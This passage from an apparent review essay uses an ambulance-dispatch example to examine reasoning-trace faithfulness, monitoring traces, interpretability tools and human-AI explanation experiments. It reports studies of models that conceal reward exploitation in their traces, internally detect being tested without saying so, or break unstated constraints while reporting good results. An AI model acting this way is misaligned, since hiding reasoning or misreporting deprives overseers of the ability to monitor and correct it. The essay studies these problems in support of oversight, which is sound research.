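The test covers only influences that the experimenter planted. In ordinary use nobody knows the true basis of an answer, so there is nothing to compare the trace with. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose work Young cites, also found unfaithful reasoning without planted cues, but they define unfaithfulness more broadly than failing to mention a hint. Control room staff could at least test the influences they suspect by running old calls through the model with and without a note that dispatchers usually prefer the bridge, then checking whether the proposals change and whether the reasons mention the note.

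*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to re-examine option C and find a good argument for it, which then determines the answer. A trace that left out the professor's opinion would be incomplete, but it would still give the argument behind the answer. The hint test scores such a trace the same as one with an argument invented after the model had chosen its answer.

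The opposite error is also possible, because a trace can mention a cue that had no influence on the decision. The same paper uses a language model as judge partly because a word search cannot tell whether a trace uses a cue or only mentions it.

Some changes of answer will also be coincidences. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a close decision, and with four options, a random change will land on the hinted answer about a third of the time. The test would count these cases as influenced by the hint and wrongly penalize the model for not mentioning it. Young reduced this risk by switching off random variation in the models' output, but did not compare the hints with an irrelevant added sentence.

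Other tests measure whether the written steps affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after someone has corrupted its third step, that step probably had little effect on the answer. They found that the influence of the written reasoning varied a great deal from task to task. A newer method changes the model instead of the text, making it unlearn the knowledge that one step relies on and checking whether the answer changes.

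*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that editing the text and editing the model give related but different results. Researchers have tried to check such tests against cases where they know the truth, using traces labelled by experts or tasks whose output reveals which intermediate steps must have occurred. The same paper cautions that what counts as the truth in these cases is specific to the tasks used. A vendor's claim that its model is "80 per cent faithful" would therefore mean little unless the vendor also named the test, the cues and the judge.

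### Accounts or evidence

Palod and colleagues argue against reading traces as "provenance explanations", or accounts of where an answer came from. They cite the evidence that traces can be unfaithful, and experiments in which traces did not have to make sense for models to answer correctly. If meaningless text can help a model reach the right answer, a trace's usefulness is no reason to believe what it appears to describe. They also worry about the effect on users, because in their own experiment traces led people to accept more answers, including wrong ones.

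*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) brings together research suggesting that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. Levy and colleagues regard a reasoning trace as an "externalized computational state", more like marks on a scratchpad than a message to a reader. Boppana and colleagues describe "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. For example, a control-room model might spend a page weighing the motorway against the bridge when it had already chosen the bridge in the first line. The dispatcher would wrongly conclude that the model had seriously considered the motorway.

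Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, defend a more limited use of reasoning traces, in which people or other AI systems read them for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They concede that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, but point out that this is true of every known method of overseeing AI. They recommend monitoring traces alongside other safeguards.

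The case for trusting a model's stated reasoning is strongest for tasks that the model cannot do without writing. A model can add 36 and 59 in the computation behind a single word, so its account of the sum may differ from how it added them. Assigning twelve ambulances to five emergencies may take more steps than fit into that computation. If so, the model has to write down intermediate assignments and read them back, and a dispatcher can read them too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two pieces of work that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

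This argument also changes what the hint test results imply. A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out, so it does not need to write about the hint. It could therefore score low on these tests even if its traces are quite reliable on hard problems. But the need to work through a problem only guarantees that the intermediate results appear in the trace. A bias towards routes that the dispatcher has accepted before would also take no working out, so it could influence a long and otherwise accurate plan without appearing in the trace.

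Baker and colleagues argue, in Young's summary, that a reasoning trace can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror the model's computation, provided it tends to contain warning signs when the model behaves badly. The evidence for this is mixed. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. In Young's experiment, too, models acknowledged the rule-breaking cues more often than the professor's opinion. But Yanda Chen's group found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, which a monitor ought to catch, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

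The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of a trace. Palod and colleagues are right that a dispatcher should not assume that a trace shows why the AI chose the bridge. Korbak and colleagues are right that the dispatcher has good reason to check before sending the crew if the trace contains the words "bridge record probably out of date". A trace without such a warning provides only weak reassurance.

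Korbak and colleagues also called this opportunity fragile, and by the end of 2026 it showed signs of shrinking. The argument that models need to write out their reasoning weakens as they learn to do more without writing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what AI systems are doing.

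### Reading the model's internal activity

Lindsey wants tools that look inside the model partly because written reasoning is declining. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work. It now puts more effort into tools that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including ones that monitor internal activity for things the model does not write down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that a team at Google DeepMind had made a year earlier.

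One such tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates internal activity into ordinary language. It is built from two copies of the model under study. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the numbers.

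Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the tool in safety checks and found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although its text never mentioned one. A person reading only the trace would have taken the model's good behaviour as typical, when it might have depended on the model detecting a test. In a human-AI team, a similar tool could in principle show that a route proposal drew on the dispatcher's past preferences when the stated reason was the road data.

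Anthropic already bases some monitors of its deployed models on such tools. But Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main safeguard, and published work shows several ways they can fail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training does not explicitly reward faithful or even understandable descriptions. The two copies could end up using wording that allows a good reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods, which an operator in the middle of a shift does not have time to do.

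Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out, as words, the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. In the original version, noise from some parts of the text corrupted the readings, and users would have had no easy way to tell which words were spurious. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced the noise by giving less weight to the groups of readings that caused it, then filtered out spurious words. The improved version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

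Even when they worked, the wiring diagrams behind the addition example captured only a small part of what the model was doing, so they could have missed the path that mattered. The model's explanation included carrying a 1, but the diagram showed no carrying. This mismatch was persuasive because the researchers also found the two paths that did produce 95. An empty diagram would have been much weaker evidence, as in the cosine example, where the researchers could not rule out a calculation that their method failed to detect.

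## Whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes

An explanation can help an operator even if it does not show how the AI decided. If the screen gives "bridge open" as the reason for a route, the dispatcher can call the police to check, regardless of how much the bridge record influenced the proposal. Many experiments therefore test whether people who see an AI's reasons accept more of its right answers and reject more of its wrong ones, without testing whether the reasons are faithful.

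Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, others did the same for 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. It was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For a review, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer, and for a logic question it was a sentence or two arguing for the chosen option.

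Explanations did not improve overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 per cent right, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89 per cent, and people who also saw an explanation of that answer got 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, and those written by one of the researchers did no better than automatic ones. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more often in both cases.

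The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did 5 per cent better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could classify those reviews correctly without help, and everyone found out after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants therefore saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to discount it.

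### Beating the better member

On the beer reviews, the person and the AI together were more accurate than either of them alone. Researchers call this complementary performance, or human-AI synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the condition in terms of errors:

team's error < the smaller of (person's error, AI's error)

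The teams that saw only the AI's confidence had an error rate of 11 per cent, lower than the 18 per cent for people alone and the 16 per cent for the AI alone.

Bansal and colleagues insisted on this standard because earlier experiments had made explanations look better than they were. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51 per cent right alone and 75 per cent with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone got 87 per cent. When an AI is that much better than the person, anything that persuades the person to agree with it will raise the team's accuracy, whether or not it helps the person recognise a mistake. Blind agreement doesn't raise accuracy when the two are equally good.

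Ferrario and colleagues describe weaknesses in this standard too. Nobody can apply it until the right answers are known, so it can't help a dispatcher during a call. It is purely relative, so a poor operator and a poor AI can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It also ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort it takes. A control room that doubled the time spent on every call and picked one more good route in a thousand would still have achieved complementary performance.

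### What the pooled experiments find

Most human-AI teams do not achieve synergy, which means doing better than both the person and the AI would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, teams did better than the person alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person and the AI, by 0.23. Teams tended to beat both when the person was the stronger of the two and to fall short when the AI was. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence led to synergy.

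Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found the same pattern. Teams beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams fell short of whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.35.

This time explanations were associated with larger gains, but the paper reports the link only for gains over people working alone. The AI was clearly stronger than the people in decision tasks, so, as with the hotel reviews, explanations could have produced the same result merely by making people more likely to agree with the AI. The evidence on explanations is also correlational, since experiments with and without them differed in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked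 only small samples of that work.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that these averages are too pessimistic because participants rarely had a chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study gave people one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, teams did worse than their better member by 0.31. When people got both, teams did better by 0.3, but that estimate is based on 24 comparisons and its range of uncertainty includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

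People plausibly need feedback to learn which explanations go with wrong answers, but none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the evidence comes from comparing different experiments. A positive average is also hard to interpret, as Bansal and colleagues' results show. Their participants got feedback after every item, and those who saw explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but so did those who saw only the AI's confidence. To find out whether feedback makes explanations more useful, researchers would need to vary the two separately in one experiment.

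### Science problems too hard to check

All these figures mix cases where people could have worked out the answer with cases where they could not. Palod and colleagues removed most of the first kind by giving high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an argument about these problems but usually not enough to solve them. There were five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight of the AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

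One group saw only DeepSeek R1's answer. A second also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and a third saw the answer with a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw the answer with an explanation that another model wrote afterwards. For one group, the explanation argued that the answer was right, and for the other, it argued both for and against the answer.

The paper reports each group's accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted. Since half the answers were wrong, these two figures determine the rest:

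wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

For the group with traces, this is 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604, or about 0.55. The table also shows sensitivity, calculated from the same figures, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
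| **Reasoning trace** | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |
| **Summary of the trace** | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| **Argument for the answer** | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| **Arguments for and against** | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

(The paper also gives the acceptance of wrong answers directly, with slightly different numbers: 54.2 per cent for the answer alone and 54.0 per cent with the trace.)

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. People who read traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and at most two points more of the wrong ones, whereas pure persuasion would have raised both by similar amounts. Measured by sensitivity, traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as two-sided explanations did, but people who read traces were more inclined to agree. Response bias was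 −0.42 with traces, −0.19 with two-sided explanations and −0.18 with the answer alone. As in the vehicle experiments, almost all the benefit of the extra information came from people accepting more good advice.

The paper's own measure of false trust points the same way. It is the share of wrong answers among all those a person accepted:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

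False trust was highest, at 47.3 per cent, among people who saw only the answer. It was 43.9 per cent with one-sided explanations, 41.9 per cent with traces and 40.9 per cent with arguments for and against. Yet the paper says traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. A footnote attributes the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge, but researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

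With 25 people in each group, each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements. A difference between 47 and 54 per cent could easily arise by chance in a sample that small, so the advantage of two-sided explanations in catching errors is promising but unconfirmed. The increase in right answers accepted with traces is less likely to be due to chance.

Participants said that 56.5 per cent of the traces had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In those cases they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly, because most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong. Being unable to make sense of a trace may therefore be a good reason to doubt the answer, but finding a trace convincing is much weaker evidence that the answer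 is right.

### Arguments for and against

A two-sided explanation gives the reader a specific reason why the answer might be wrong, which a trace or a justification often leaves out. Palod and colleagues compare it to academic peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor decides. In the ambulance example, the case for the bridge might be that it is the shortest route and traffic is light, and the case against it might be that the closure record is 20 minutes old.

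Bansal and colleagues tested ways of explaining an AI's answers on reviews and logic questions. One display highlighted the best evidence for the AI's answer and for the alternative, so that a reader would see both the positive opening of a review and its negative ending. Another showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. In the review tasks, the AI's confidence was below that threshold for seven of its eight mistakes. People who saw this second display agreed with the AI less when it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

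Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons. A person who starts to doubt the AI still has to find the right answer, and the second argument may not help. Also, when the AI was confident and wrong, the display showed only an argument for the wrong answer.

Objections can also lead people to reject correct answers. A model told to argue against every answer will object to the correct ones too, and people in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted fewer correct answers with two-sided explanations than with traces. The objections may be least useful to people who need no help. When participants said they knew the answer to a problem at once, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who saw arguments on both sides. There were few such cases, so the gap may not be reliable. When participants thought they could solve a problem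 given more time, those who saw two-sided explanations did best, judging the AI's answer correctly 64 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who saw the answer alone.

### Finding the faulty step

People can use a reasoning trace to judge an answer or to find the step that went wrong, and the trace's format might make finding that step easier or harder. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve the same arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They inserted a single error into some of the traces and asked 50 people to find it.

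| Format | Chosen as favourite | Errors located | False alarms on sound traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan first, then its execution** | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| **Plain step-by-step reasoning** | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| **Smaller problems solved in order** | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| **General template, then its application** | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| **Direct answer** | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| **Majority answer from several attempts** | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

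The plan was the favourite format but among the worst for finding errors. Lim and colleagues warn that a plan or a template can make reasoning look well organised while drawing attention away from the faulty step. But they overstate the conflict between preference and performance, since only thirteen people preferred the plan, against eleven who preferred plain steps. Each person searched each format for errors only once, so each row of results is based on at most 50 judgements, and the false-alarm rates differ by only a few people. The large gap between plain steps and plans in locating errors is more convincing.

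Other displays are meant to make long traces readable. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) divided traces into labelled phases with summaries that readers could open to see the full text. Eighteen people understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort using this display than reading the raw trace. Lim and colleagues' results suggest that better comprehension may not help people find mistakes.

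Some mistakes are hard to find however an explanation is laid out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short text about a moral situation, along with an AI's verdict and its reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or contained one kind of error, and the researchers asked people whether it contained a factual or logical mistake. People spotted 69 per cent of contradictions and 66 per cent of invented details, but only 39 per cent of omissions, where the reasoning skipped a fact or step that the conclusion needed. They also reported mistakes in 15.5 per cent of the cases where the reasoning was sound, so some of the omissions they spotted were probably lucky guesses.

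Operators should expect omissions more often than any other error. When six models reasoned about similar scenarios without any tampering, about 56 to 68 per cent of their reasoning chains left out something important, as judged by GPT-5.2, which was one of the six. For example, a model may recommend the bridge without mentioning the age of the closure record, and every sentence the dispatcher reads may still be true. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought a missing step too obvious to state, in which case they had not really overlooked an error.

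Confident wording made people less likely to report mistakes. They reported a mistake in 40.5 per cent of reasoning chains that used phrases such as "without doubt", against 47.0 per cent of chains with neutral wording, but trusted the system equally in both cases. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much (an average of 3.1 on a seven-point scale) as people who had read sound reasoning (3.2). All these participants were asked directly about errors, so a dispatcher in the middle of a shift, without that prompt, would probably notice fewer.

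### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

The clearest case of explanations helping people catch errors comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked 48 of its workers to inspect 200 images of circuit boards. All of them saw an AI's quality score and a reference image of a faultless board, and half also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They all saw a similar score and half also saw a heatmap, but none had a reference image.

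| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right predictions followed** | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| **Wrong predictions overruled** | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound items that people passed and the share of faulty items that they caught. The AI alone scored 95.6 per cent on the circuit boards and 82.2 per cent on the X-rays, so in both experiments the average person did slightly better than the AI with a heatmap and worse without one. People did not take significantly longer with the heatmap in either experiment.

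Senoner and colleagues attribute the improvement to experts following right predictions and overruling wrong ones. That is true of the factory workers, but the radiologists became more accurate overall while overruling fewer of the AI's mistakes, the same pattern Bansal and colleagues found. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so workers with heatmaps caught on average about half a mistake more, out of five, than workers without them. In the factory, too, most of the benefit came from workers rejecting correct predictions less often.

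The form of the explanation does not account for the difference. The radiologists' heatmap and the highlighted words in the beer reviews both mark what counted most towards the AI's answer, and the factory heatmap similarly marks where the AI saw a difference from a faultless board. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared explanations of this kind with ones that show similar examples, and with a combination of the two. None improved how the 274 participants relied on the AI, compared with advice without an explanation. Participants accepted wrong advice more often when the explanations included examples, although these explanations seemed to make the AI easier to interpret.

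### When checking is cheaper than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person can either trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is quicker than solving the maze.

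Highlighted words can help a person check an AI's answers to some questions. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show that a review is positive, because the reviewer may have hated everything else. An AI can also reach a correct answer for a bad reason, and a person who spots the bad reason may reject the answer. On this account, whether an explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer matters little for a single decision. A valid path through a maze, for example, proves there is a way out even if the AI guessed first and drew the path afterwards.

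In support, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. In 21, they judged that the explanation did not allow this, and the team failed to outperform both members. In the remaining three, including two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, the team outperformed both members, but it also did so without explanations. This close match calls for some caution, because whether an explanation allows verification is a matter of judgement, and Fok and Weld made that judgement after the results were published.

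Experiments that vary the effort of checking provide a fairer test. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they stand to gain. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI helped participants find the exit of a maze. Explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong answers when the maze was hard, but made no difference when it was easy. Overreliance also fell further when explanations were easier to understand and when correct answers paid more. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

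These studies changed one thing at a time, so they are good evidence that the effort of checking matters in mazes. Several results from other tasks are consistent with this. Factory workers could compare the marked spot with the same spot on a faultless board. Radiologists had a marked spot but nothing to compare it with, so they still had to decide whether the shadow was a lesion. Readers of moral reasoning could check an invented detail against the picture, but had nothing to check when a detail was left out. The short reasons in the convoy experiments were also easy to check. However, nobody designed these other experiments to test this idea, and the factory and radiology experiments differed in many ways besides the reference image.

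Verification is best seen as the most dependable way for an explanation to expose a mistake, but not the only one. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could rarely verify, yet reasoning traces still made participants better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps people noticed when a trace was confused and took that as a clue that the answer was poor. People can also learn from feedback where a system tends to make mistakes. A photographer who knows that automatic exposure goes wrong in snow will override it there without checking its calculation.

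Even a perfect check does only half the job, because the person must then do better than the AI. If a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the cases it gets wrong, a team that catches every mistake scores:

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI is right 10 per cent of the time, and two people can always tell when it is right. With the AI's help, the person who is right 80 per cent of the time alone reaches 82 per cent, and the person who is right 50 per cent of the time alone reaches 55 per cent. If a router is right on 80 per cent of calls and a dispatcher finds the best route on 60 per cent of the rest, together they can be right on at most 92 per cent of calls.

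For the dispatcher, "bridge open, record 20 minutes old" is almost as easy to check as a path drawn through a maze, since one phone call can refute it. But a call confirming that the bridge is open shows only that the route is possible, not that it is the fastest. Fok and Weld discuss a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest. They expect that drawing the path to its chosen exit would not help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. By the same reasoning, the control-room screen should show the best motorway route next to the bridge route, with the assumptions behind each.

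The cost-benefit account also explains why good explanations may go unread. Suppose a wrong route makes the patient wait ten minutes longer, and checking the AI's proposed route delays the ambulance but always reveals a mistake. If the AI is wrong on one call in five, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than two minutes. If it is wrong on one call in a hundred, the limit is six seconds. As the AI improves, its explanations must therefore become quicker to check, or a sensible dispatcher will stop checking them.

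## What the AI must be able to see of the person

A good explanation may lead the dispatcher to reject the east bridge, but the AI will propose it again for the next ambulance unless it learns from the rejection. An AI can learn about a person by being told, by asking, by inferring from what the person does, or by measuring the person with sensors. The best method depends on whether the AI needs to know a goal, a fact, a reason or the person's current state.

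Researchers know less about transparency from the person to the AI than about transparency from the AI to the person. In *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018), Jessie Chen, who led the work on the SAT model, only hypothesized that transparency from the person "should support the agent's planning and performance", and she expected it to be hard to achieve in real time. Many later experiments have replaced the person with a simulated user or a prepared script. They show what an AI does with the information it receives, but not whether a busy operator would supply it.

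### Goals and constraints

The dispatcher's goal is the earliest arrival for this patient, and the constraint is keeping one ambulance free on the near side of the river. The dispatcher could state both, but people leave things out, and the consequences depend on what they omit.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 48 computer tasks for AI agents, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs. Each task had full instructions and six other versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models worked on the tasks in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context), for a total of 20,160 runs.

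| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full** | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| **Goal missing** | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| **Context missing** | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| **Constraints missing** | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal is easy to notice, because the agent stops or produces the wrong thing. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as many tasks as before, but every finished run broke a rule they had not been told. Huang and colleagues had supplied tools that made breaking the rules possible, so the figures do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. But the danger is the same in a control room, where a router that has no information about the reserve will send the last ambulance across the river and report a good arrival time.

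The agent could ask, but agents in these tests rarely asked about constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average result under full instructions. The estimated success rate rose by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when the constraints were. Agents probably ask when they get stuck, and a constraint they haven't been told about doesn't stop them from continuing.

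Questions can also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of a task. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned the goal had a 0.40 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Learning it at 10 per cent raised this to 0.78, almost as good as knowing it from the start. Learning it at 30 per cent raised it only to 0.50, and learning it at 70 per cent didn't help. When agents lacked an input, such as which data source to use, supplying it at 10 per cent raised success from 0.33 to 0.46, but supplying it at 30 or 50 per cent raised it only to 0.36. Most of the benefit was therefore gone by 30 per cent, although the paper describes missing inputs as worth supplying until about halfway.

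When Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether and when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, so the finding about the best time to ask will probably stay relevant longer than the finding about which models ask.

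Telling a model to ask when unsure does not solve the problem. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model, rewarding each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability that a second, fixed model gave to the right answer. A separate reward taught the model when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), which describes another training method, reports that its agent asked for clarification before answering on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, its decision whether to ask was correct 83.95 per cent of the time.

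*Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied software tasks, points out that asking too many questions wastes the user's effort and fills the model's input with irrelevant answers. It also distinguishes whether the user can answer a question from whether the answer would help. Both this study and Gulati and colleagues' sessions used a simulated user, but a real dispatcher with two callers waiting may ignore the question or answer it wrongly. It makes sense to ask about the reserve ambulance at the start of the shift, when nobody is waiting for the answer and it will apply to every later call.

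### Learning a goal by watching

People can't state everything they want, so researchers have tried to have machines work it out from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts efficiently and finds a reward function, a numerical description of what they value, that would explain their actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in this method. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to bring that person coffee. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare coffee is or what happens if the pot stays on the heat.

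Their alternative treats the person and the robot as players in one game. Both see the current situation and each other's actions. Only the person knows the objective, θ, but both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot therefore gains by learning what the person wants, and the person gains by teaching it, with no separate reward for learning or teaching.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with paperclips and staples, whose value to the person is:

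value = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person likes paperclips slightly more. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects the person to choose this way learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it started with every value equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 at the start and gains 3.2 later.

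An action's meaning depends on why the person chose it, so the AI needs a model of the person's reasons. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states formally that what the AI should conclude from one action depends on everything the person would have done under other goals. For example, a dispatcher who sends a crew by the motorway might prefer motorways, or might be testing whether the routing AI learns from corrections. If the AI has the wrong model of the dispatcher, it will misinterpret the choice even when its log is accurate.

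For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures, in which an assistant helped a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. The assistant predicted both the plan and the player's next actions, and used those predictions to choose its own actions. When it built walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. With a simulated player, it built 27 per cent of the structure and cut the player's actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate one.

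This success depended on a realistic model of players. Simulated players trained only to maximise reward predicted people's actions badly. They finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, whereas people finished 25 per cent. The best models combined planning with imitation of recorded human play.

As another safeguard, Lyons proposed that the AI display what it has inferred so that the person can correct it. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) tested a version in which an agent showed teammates what it had inferred about their goals. People felt that the collaboration was better, but the team did not reliably perform better, perhaps because reading the display distracted them from the task.

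### Facts that only the person has

In Minecraft, the player and the assistant see the same blocks, and only the plan is hidden. The dispatcher also has information about the world that the router lacks, namely that the bridge is closed. The most direct remedy is for the dispatcher to mark the closure on the map. The router could also ask whether the bridge is open, but it would first need some sign that its record might be wrong, such as the record's age. Software that transcribed incoming calls could pick up the closure without anyone typing it in, but it might confuse two bridges or treat a rumour as fact.

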